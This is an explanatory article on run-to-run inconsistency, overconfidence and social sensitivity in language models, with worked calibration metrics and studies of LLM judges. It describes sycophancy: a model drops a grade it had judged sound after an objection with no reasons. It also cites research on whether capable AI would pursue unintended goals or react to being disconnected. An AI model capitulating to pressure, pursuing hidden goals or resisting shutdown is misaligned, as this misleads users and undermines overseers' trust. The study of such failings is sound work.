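# Inconsistent judgement, overconfidence and social sensitivity in frontier AI systems

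## What are inconsistency, overconfidence and social sensitivity, and how are they measured?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them as assistants. People use these assistants to write, and also to judge things such as essays, insurance claims and job applications. A good judge gives the same verdict on the same case, knows roughly how often their verdicts are wrong, and changes a verdict only for a good reason. Researchers test language models on all three.

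An employer asks a model to grade a job application out of ten and to estimate the probability that a panel of experts would give the same grade. The model gives it a 7, with a probability of 95%. When he submits the identical application in a new conversation, the model gives it a 5, again with a probability of 95%. He replies that 5 seems far too low, without saying why, and the model apologises and raises the grade to 8.

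The application was the same when the model gave it a 7 and when it gave it a 5. Differences between answers to an identical input on separate runs are called run-to-run variability. The panel can give only one grade, so at least one of the two answers is wrong, and 95% confidence in both seems too high. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Two answers are too few to establish it, because even a model that was right 95% of the time would get at least one of two answers wrong up to 10% of the time, so tests use hundreds or thousands of questions. The grade rose from 5 to 8 after a message that contained an opinion and no facts. This is an example of social sensitivity, a change in a model's judgement caused by what other people or agents think or want, whether or not that is evidence.

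### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40% at the point where the grade belongs, the employer would see a 7 about 60% of the time over many runs.

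Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5 it becomes about 69 to 31, and at 2 about 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the employer a 7 every time, even though the model's original probability for "5" is still 40%.

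Users of recent models often cannot change this setting. According to an error message that developers quote in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for customers who use Anthropic's model through OpenRouter.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model may not answer a question, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and, commonly, on human preferences. For the latter, people compare answers to the same request, a second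 model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this training can reward agreement.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in post-training to write out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is also sampled token by token, so two runs on the same question can reason differently and give different grades. OpenAI gives developers an effort setting, starting at "none", that limits how much its models reason. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

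### Noise and bias

Suppose the employer runs the application five times and the panel's grade is 7. If the model returns 5, 9, 7, 8 and 6, its errors are noise, because the grades scatter around the right value and average out to it. If it returns 5 every time, the repeated two-point error is bias. Averaging many runs removes noise but not bias. Real models show both, and error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from a repeated mistake.

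Noise is much easier to measure than bias, because anyone can submit the same input again and count the differences. Measuring bias requires a right answer to compare with, and a job application may not have one, or may have a panel whose members disagree. A model that gives a 5 every time will therefore look dependable to an employer who checks only for consistency.

Testers who only repeat an identical input also miss prompt sensitivity, a different kind of instability in which the answer changes with wording, option order or format that should not matter. Suppose the grade falls from 7 to 5 whenever the CV comes after the cover letter. Each order gives steady results, so testers find the problem only by varying such details on purpose.

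### Where a confidence figure comes from

The employer got his 95% by asking for it, but confidence can also be measured in other ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for models used in medical consultation. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen measure agreement between repeated answers, and four have the model state its confidence.

A model produces token probabilities as it writes its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that length alone does not lower the score. For example, an answer with two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, scores 0.6. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses P(True)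 alongside other methods.

A token probability measures how likely certain words are to follow a certain text, which differs from how likely they are to be true. Kim and Kang show how much this probability depends on the preceding text. They tested five open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B), holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers scored 0.149 on average after the question alone, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure.

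The ranking of the answers by token probability changed too. Kim and Kang measured this with AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC for token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757 between the two contexts, while the AUROC for the confidence the models stated in words stayed at 0.702. A researcher could therefore have found either method better, depending on where they read the token probability, which may partly explain why earlier comparisons of the two disagree.

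Testers can estimate confidence from agreement between samples, without access to the model's probabilities. The tester asks the same question ten times, and if eight answers match, the confidence is 80%. Free text makes matching harder, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual remedy, semantic entropy. A second program groups answers that imply each other, and the tester computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. For ten equally weighted answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 0.69 if they split five to five (using natural logarithms).

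Such methods assume that a confident model should give stable answers, but stable answers can still be wrong (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). A biased model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a perfect agreement score. Some researchers therefore compare answers across different models, which often make different mistakes.

Stated confidence is a model's estimate, given in words or numbers when asked, of the probability that its answer is right. Kim and Kang asked for the answer and the probability in a single reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* has the model answer first, then presents the question and the proposed answer again and asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain").

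However the question is worded, the model's stated confidence is sampled text. A model usually produces 95 as a "9" and then a "5", sampling each from a distribution over digits, so another run might have produced 85. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes computing a finer estimate from the probabilities of the digits instead of using the single sampled number. This requires access to token probabilities, which outsiders lack for many leading models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote an error message that rules out such requests for reasoning models, although one user did get some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

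Researchers often fall back on stated confidence because it works on both open and closed models and needs one reply instead of ten. For these reasons, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Confidence Bench* to compare 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. They acknowledge that the number a model gives may partly reflect how it follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request, rather than any underlying uncertainty.

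### Scoring confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model gets 80% of answers right when it states 80% confidence. The simplest check subtracts average accuracy from average confidence, and a positive result indicates overconfidence. However, errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on half of its questions and get 70% of them right, then state 60% on the other half and get 80% right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the difference is zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 points in each half. The same cancellation can hide the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions together with underconfidence on easy ones.

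Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancelling. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The model just described has a 20-point gap in both of its bins, so its ECE is 0.20. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the tester chooses.

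The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time but states 90% on every question is off by 0.1 on its right answers and 0.9 on its wrong ones, so its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it stated 70% every time, its score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

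No other fixed number would have done better than 70%. If a model is right with probability p and states q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it was 0.04 for the model that said 90%. The second term remains even when q equals p. Because the best strategy is to report the true chance of being right, statisticians call this measure a proper scoring rule.

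Someone who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 by the same formula. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this score as the baseline for their four-option questions. It is lower, and so better, than the 0.21 of the model that was right 70% of the time and stated 70% confidence, because it is easier to predict whether an answer is right when the chance is 25% than when it is 70%. A Brier score above 0.1875 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at answering questions than a guesser, and comparing Brier scores between an easy test and a hard one is risky.

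A model can get below 0.21 at the same accuracy by giving high confidence on the questions it will get right and low confidence on the rest. The table shows the calculation for some invented models.

| What the model states | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 70% | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
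| 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on 40 questions (16 right) | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 70% | +30 points | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 25% on random guesses among four options | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) separates calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the example of a model that states 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. These figures sort the answers perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. A model that says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

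Servajean and Servajean add that a fair comparison must allow for how well each model does the task, because a model with little information about the answer also has little about whether its answer is right. They use a ratio from psychology, meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 1 when the confidence ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three simple tasks, such as spotting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence.

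### When a change of answer is a fault

The employer's objection moved the grade from 5 to 8. Whether that was a mistake depends on how strong the objection was as evidence. Suppose the model only has to decide whether the candidate is suitable, and it gives "suitable" a probability of 70%. A recruiter who has judged the case independently, and who is right 80% of the time whether or not a candidate is suitable, says "unsuitable". The recruiter would say this 20% of the time if the candidate were suitable and 80% of the time if not. The probability of "suitable" therefore falls to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%, and the model should change its answer. If the objection instead comes from someone who would have objected to any verdict, it is equally likely whether or not the candidate is suitable, so the probability should stay at 70%.

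The same arithmetic applies to a group, but five people who copied a sixth add no evidence beyond what the sixth provides. *Collective Behaviours*, an article on social norms, gives the usual condition under which a lone dissenter may fairly infer that the majority is right, which is that there is no plausible reason to doubt that its members are telling the truth.

Pushback is a user's message that disputes or questions an answer. A model capitulates if it gives up a correct answer in response, and corrects itself if it gives up a wrong one. A test of social sensitivity has to measure both, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on capitulation but would also fail to correct real errors that users pointed out.

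A model can also change its answer after reading an opinion without responding to the person who holds it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, all from 2024, so the figures are dated. Each model was asked a question, shown some text, and asked again. A plain request to double-check turned 10.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. Six unsigned lines reading "The answer is X", where X was a wrong option, raised this to 66.5%, and a panel of expert professors endorsing a wrong option raised it to 79.4%. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated claim, and only about 13 points came from the experts. The unsigned lines also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when they gave the right option. To measure a social effect, a study needs to compare the result for the experts with the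 results for both the plain request and the unsigned lines.

Psychologists had faced a similar problem with people. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform with what another person expects, as when someone agrees aloud with colleagues to fit in but privately thinks they are wrong. In their example of purely informational influence, someone judges by eye which of two lines is longer, then gets the opposite result from a reliable measuring instrument. That person may well accept the instrument's result, but only as evidence, since the instrument has no expectations to meet.

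To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the lengths of lines after hearing or seeing wrong answers from others, a procedure they took from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student had 24 chances to follow the others into an error. Students who sat face to face with the others did so 7.08 times on average, and students who pressed buttons behind partitions did so 5.92 times. Other students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. These students followed the others 12.47 times, and nearly half of them mentioned a sense of obligation to the group. Because students sat behind partitions with or without the promise of tickets, Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. They took the errors that remained under anonymity as a sign of informational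 influence, but noted that some students had not understood that they were anonymous.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to six language models, using a question with no right answer. The prompt places the model in a meeting of twenty that must choose whether to display a banana or an apple, assigns it a preference, and reports that some other members favour the other fruit. To add informational influence, the prompt mentions that those members have seen the room. To add normative influence, it says that the ballot is named or that the vote will affect later evaluations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hardly reacted to the named ballot but followed the others far more often when the prompt mentioned evaluations. The experiment separates the two influences neatly, but a preference assigned by the prompt is easy to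 give up, so the results cannot show whether a model would abandon a judgement it had reached by itself.

Researchers mostly study deference to a user and deference to a group under separate names. Sycophancy is fitting answers to what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A conformity shift is the change in how often a model picks an option after it is told that others picked it. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that both come from one sensitivity to the social and emotional tone of a message, which overrides what the model has learned. That view does not easily explain Hu and Qu's experiment, in which unsigned lines with no social tone still produced most of the effect. But Hu and Qu used small models and did not test a displeased user.

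## Does a model give the same judgement twice?

Much of the evidence on run-to-run variability comes from models that judge other models' answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use these judges to compare new models with old ones on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing emails or programs, because paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. The developer shows the judge a request and both models' answers, and asks which answer is better. These verdicts determine positions in public rankings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that developers also use them as rewards in training, so they can shape the next model.

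Comparing chatbot answers is a good test of whether a model repeats its judgements, because the request and the answers are fixed text that anyone can submit again. The verdict is one of a few labels, so two runs either match or differ. Researchers have hundreds of cases, some easy and some close, and can see which ones get different verdicts. But a model may change its verdict more or less often when it is choosing between job applicants, deciding a court case or picking a treatment.

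### Repeating an identical input

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 500 programming and mathematics requests. The answers came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and stayed the same throughout. The judge was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which Yorke ran at temperature zero in October 2026. It compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time chose one of five labels, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. Yorke coded the labels from −2 to 2 and averaged the two scores for each pair. An average above zero counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, below zero as a loss, and zero as a tie. The total score put these averages on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are level.

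Three runs of this setup gave total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. On average, 21.2% of the requests changed outcome between two runs.

The total can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model compares ten pairs of job applicants, each with one applicant from agency A and one from agency B, and prefers A's applicant in pairs 1 to 6. On a second run it prefers A's applicant in pairs 1 to 5 and in pair 7. Agency A wins six out of ten both times, but the verdicts for pairs 6 and 7 have changed, so the results for those applicants depend on which run the employer uses. The changes between Yorke's first two runs also mostly cancelled. Of the 105 outcomes that changed, 56 changed in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini.

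This inconsistency hardly matters to someone who only wants to know which of the two models is better. A longer ranking is more fragile because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. When Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, it came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. The full 21.2% inconsistency affects people who act on individual verdicts, for example by using them as training labels or to flag answers for a safety review.

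Most of these changes were small. Only 2.0% of requests went from a win to a loss or the reverse, and the rest moved into or out of a tie. Changes were also more common in close cases. Yorke used the average label from a third run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted changes between the other two runs. Among requests with an average of exactly zero, 43.4% changed outcome. This fell to 33.8% at a distance of 0.5 from zero, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at 1.5 and 2. The test contained many close cases because Yorke deliberately picked two models with similar published scores. A comparison between a strong model and a weak one would probably show fewer changes.

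Even a strong preference can reverse when the judge is run again. One programming request came with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submitted programs. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. In May 2026 the judge gave a decisive win to the program that failed, but in August it reversed the verdict. The judge's model version was not fixed for those two runs, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

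*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports much lower rates. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Among cases where Gemini's verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict never changed in roughly seven cases out of eight. Gemini picked the same top models in all ten runs, though some in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

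Yorke suggests several reasons for the gap between the two studies. The answers in her test were more evenly matched, each outcome combined two verdicts instead of one, and the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning may matter most, because when Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only the label, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, which is within Ayyagari's range.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested fewer cases but repeated each one many more times. GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, a model gave its most common verdict on a pair about 86% of the time.

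This measure is more generous than Yorke's. If a judge decides a case 80 to 20, 80% of its verdicts match the majority, but two runs picked at random agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the 14% of verdicts that departed from the majority may come from a preference for whichever answer the judge saw first.

The pairs also varied widely around the average. Half of them had no more than 4% minority verdicts with GPT-4o-mini and no more than 6% with GPT-4.1-mini, while eight pairs per judge had over 20%. In the worst case, a reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and its most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs. Yagubyan calls the unstable questions hard but defines hardness by that instability, so this is weaker evidence than Yorke's that close cases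 cause the inconsistency. All 29 pairs were close in quality, and the judges gave both sets of answers an average of over 9 out of 10.

Yagubyan also had the judges grade each answer separately out of ten, which is closer to what the employer did with the job application. Repeated grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single grade could easily be a point away from the judge's average. With that spread, a fall from 7 to 5 would be rare, but an 8 and a 9 would be hard to tell apart. Grades in the middle of the scale may vary more, since an answer that averages over 9 can't go much higher.

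Agreement between the two judges was lower, with their majority verdicts matching on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%). Each majority comes from 50 runs, so chance explains little of this disagreement except on the closest pairs. Repeating the test with only one judge would not have revealed that the choice of judge changed about one result in four.

### Models that rarely change their answer

Some models are much steadier. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They showed eight models a post and one reply, and asked each model to answer, as the person who wrote the post, whether the reply had changed their mind. They ran all 3,016 pairs of replies three times at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 89.8% of the replies (Fleiss' kappa 0.835).

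Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A judge that says "yes" to nearly everything will agree with itself most of the time even if it pays no attention to the case. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of answers, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more, which here are the three runs.

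Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shows why the correction matters. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that it answered "yes" for about 80% of the replies. Two runs answering at random at that rate would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Its actual runs agreed about 96% of the time, so kappa is roughly (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.88. GPT-4o-mini agreed with itself slightly less often, about 94% of the time, but had a higher kappa (0.900) because its answers were more evenly divided between "yes" and "no".

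The steadiest models in this test were older ones. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including those two, scored between 0.875 and 0.900, all above GPT-5.5. GLM-4.7 scored 0.739. MiniMax-M2.5 was far less stable, with a kappa of 0.438, and gave the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies. These figures are totals for each model, so they do not show whether the changes fell on borderline replies.

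A model can give consistent judgements that are still poor. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models from 2024, each of which graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their grades had a correlation of only 0.275 (Llama) and 0.340 (Qwen) with the average grade from nine people, who agreed closely with one another.

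### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical inputs should give identical answers. On a company's servers they often don't, and the usual explanation starts with how computers add numbers.

A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. Suppose it keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real models use more digits, but they add a very large set of numbers for every token, and the order of addition still affects the last digits of the result.

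The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. Companies process several users' requests together in a batch to use their chips efficiently. The chip splits long sums into parts, adds each part and combines the results, and how it splits them can change with the batch size. A user who submits the same text at a busy time and at a quiet time may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

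Usually the difference is too small to matter, because one token is much more likely than any other. But sometimes two tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny change affects which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and because every later token depends on the text so far, the two answers can reach different conclusions. This could happen at many points when a judge writes several hundred words of reasoning before its verdict. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained the effect of changing batches this way in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which Yorke cites.

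Ayyagari lists two other possible causes. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token to only a few. Where a token goes can depend on which other requests are in the batch. A company may also run the same request on different types of chip on different occasions. Ayyagari treats all of these as hypotheses because he measured the changes in verdicts but did not isolate a cause.

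Other findings are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Yorke notes that a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no variation at temperature zero in open models run on their own machines, where no other users' requests shared the batch. In Yorke's own results, outcomes changed on 17.7% to 21.2% of requests when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, and on 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only the label, which left little text in which answers could diverge. However, the label-only instructions also differed in other ways and produced many more ties.

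In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority verdicts to the servers. If the order of the answers still varied in these runs, a preference for whichever answer came first is another possible cause. A judge that always preferred the first answer would split its verdicts evenly between the two answers, and one of the 29 pairs had a minority share of 50% at temperature zero.

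Some recent models don't let users change the temperature. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1. Answers from these models vary because of random sampling, as well as any variation that arises on the servers.

### Changing the wording, order or format

A test of prompt sensitivity has to allow for verdicts that change between runs of the same prompt. If a researcher rewords a prompt and the verdict changes, the new wording may be responsible, or the verdict might have changed anyway.

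Yorke dealt with the problem by running every version of the instructions at least twice. One version told the judge that the request came from a coding-assistance task, another told it to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness, and another asked for the verdict label with no explanation. Yorke then counted how many outcomes differed from the default setup, and subtracted the average share of outcomes that changed when each of the two setups was rerun. For the label-only version, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default. Rerunning the default changed 21.2% of its outcomes and rerunning the label-only version changed 5.6%, an average of 13.4%, so the excess is 28.2 percentage points.

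| Change to GPT-4.1's instructions | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change when this version is rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point between runs | 21.2% | 21.2% | – |
| Describes the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Puts accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Asks for the label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

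For the two smaller changes, most of the raw difference would have appeared even if the instructions had stayed the same. The coding description was false for the 247 mathematics requests, and its excess on those was 5.5 points. On the programming requests its excess was 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The label-only version had a large effect, mainly by making the judge less decisive. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes, while only 4.0% of requests switched from one winner to the other. This version also dropped the instructions to work out an answer first and to look for errors, so the effect can't be attributed to the missing explanation alone.

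Close cases were again the most likely to change outcome. Under the accuracy-first instructions, the requests that changed outcome had an average distance from zero of 0.69 in the default setup, compared with 1.05 for those that did not. Of the 496 requests with complete results, 131 (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs across the eight combinations of instructions.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than the accuracy-first instructions. In May 2026 Yorke gave the default instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 38.3% of outcomes differed from GPT-4.1's even though the total score moved by only 0.18 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 35.0%, and the total fell by almost four points. Kappa between different judges ranged from 0.435 to 0.549, whereas between GPT-4.1's own runs it was 0.763. (Yorke used a weighted form of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement.)

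Wording and chance are even harder to separate when each wording gets only a few runs. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by labelling identical prompts as different wordings. The true effect of wording was therefore zero, but with two runs per label, the standard calculation estimated an effect of 0.041 for the Qwen judge. Their corrected calculation, which uses the agreement between separate runs of the same prompt, gave −0.005.

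A further experiment tested how temperature affects each kind of variation. Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 cases with 48 wordings of the instructions, in both orders, four times each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut how often two runs with the same wording and order disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the part of the disagreement that came from wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B showed a smaller rise, and both models showed the increase again on new cases and new wordings.

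Lowering the temperature can remove the visible variation between runs while making the answer depend more on the prompt's wording. Suppose a judge assigns answer A a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature 1, it returns a mixture of A and B under either wording, so the choice of wording makes little difference. At temperature zero, it always returns A under the first wording and B under the second. This again happens most easily in borderline cases.

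In Yagubyan's test of wording, the two judges compared ten pairs of answers under two prompts with the same meaning, 20 times each. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. When a judge is almost evenly split between two answers, the majority over 20 runs can change by chance, so the wording may not have caused all five changes.

The order of the answers should also not affect a model's judgement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that responds only to content should choose the first answer half of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of half and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 0.2, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3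 8B by 19.2. These are averages, so a judge could favour the first answer in some cases and the second in others and still average close to half.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most consistent models, with reliability above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) when Norman and colleagues repeated the test. The two results are compatible, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

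The answer format can also affect a model's judgement. Turner, in *New Report Reveals The Quiet Biases Built Into AI Models*, describes tests by the software engineer James Padolsey on GPT-4.1 and models from the Gemini, Claude and Mistral families. The models chose the second of two options about 61% of the time, and small changes to the options' labels or wording moved this by 5 to 10%. They also rated the same text as much more sexist on a scale from A to E than on a scale from 1 to 5. Padolsey suggests that models tend to treat a high number as praise, as in a five-star review, and so avoid it for bad content. Ambiguous texts were the least stable, and some got a new category each time he changed the wording or the order of the categories. Turner doesn't report how often answers changed when the same prompt was rerun, so some of those changes may have been run-to-run variation.

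## Are a model's errors random or systematic?

Judging tasks rarely have a known correct answer, so rerunning them shows a model's noise but not its bias. When the answer is known, researchers can measure how much noise and bias each contribute to the model's error.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions, and both score 60%. The consistent model gets the same 60 questions right on every run. The variable model has a 60% chance of being right on each question, so it gets a different set of about 40 wrong each time. The score from a single run wouldn't show which model is which.

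A majority vote separates them. If a tester runs each model five times and takes the most common answer to each question, the consistent model stays at 60%. The variable model wins the vote on a question when it is right in three, four or five of the runs, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

With 25 runs its score would be about 85%. But voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly would fall to 32% with voting over five runs.

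Statisticians describe the difference with the formula

error = bias² + variance.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Error is the average squared distance between the model's scores and 1. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average score on a question and 1, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual scores and that average. The variable model averages 0.6 on each question, so its bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Its error is the sum, 0.40. The consistent model has the same error, but all of it is bias².

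Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 for the consistent model and 0.60 for the variable one.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence | Accuracy after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same 40 questions every time | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 40% chance on every question | 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 60% chance on every question | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 68% |
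| 90% chance on every question | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 99% |

### The Hot Mess study

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to the AI safety question of how a very capable AI would fail. A common worry is that it will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which would show up as bias. Alternatively, it could be a "hot mess", with errors that serve no goal and look more like industrial accidents, which would show up as variance.

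The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from the first half of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the team also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so the variance on those tests comes partly from the changed prompts and not only from randomness between runs.

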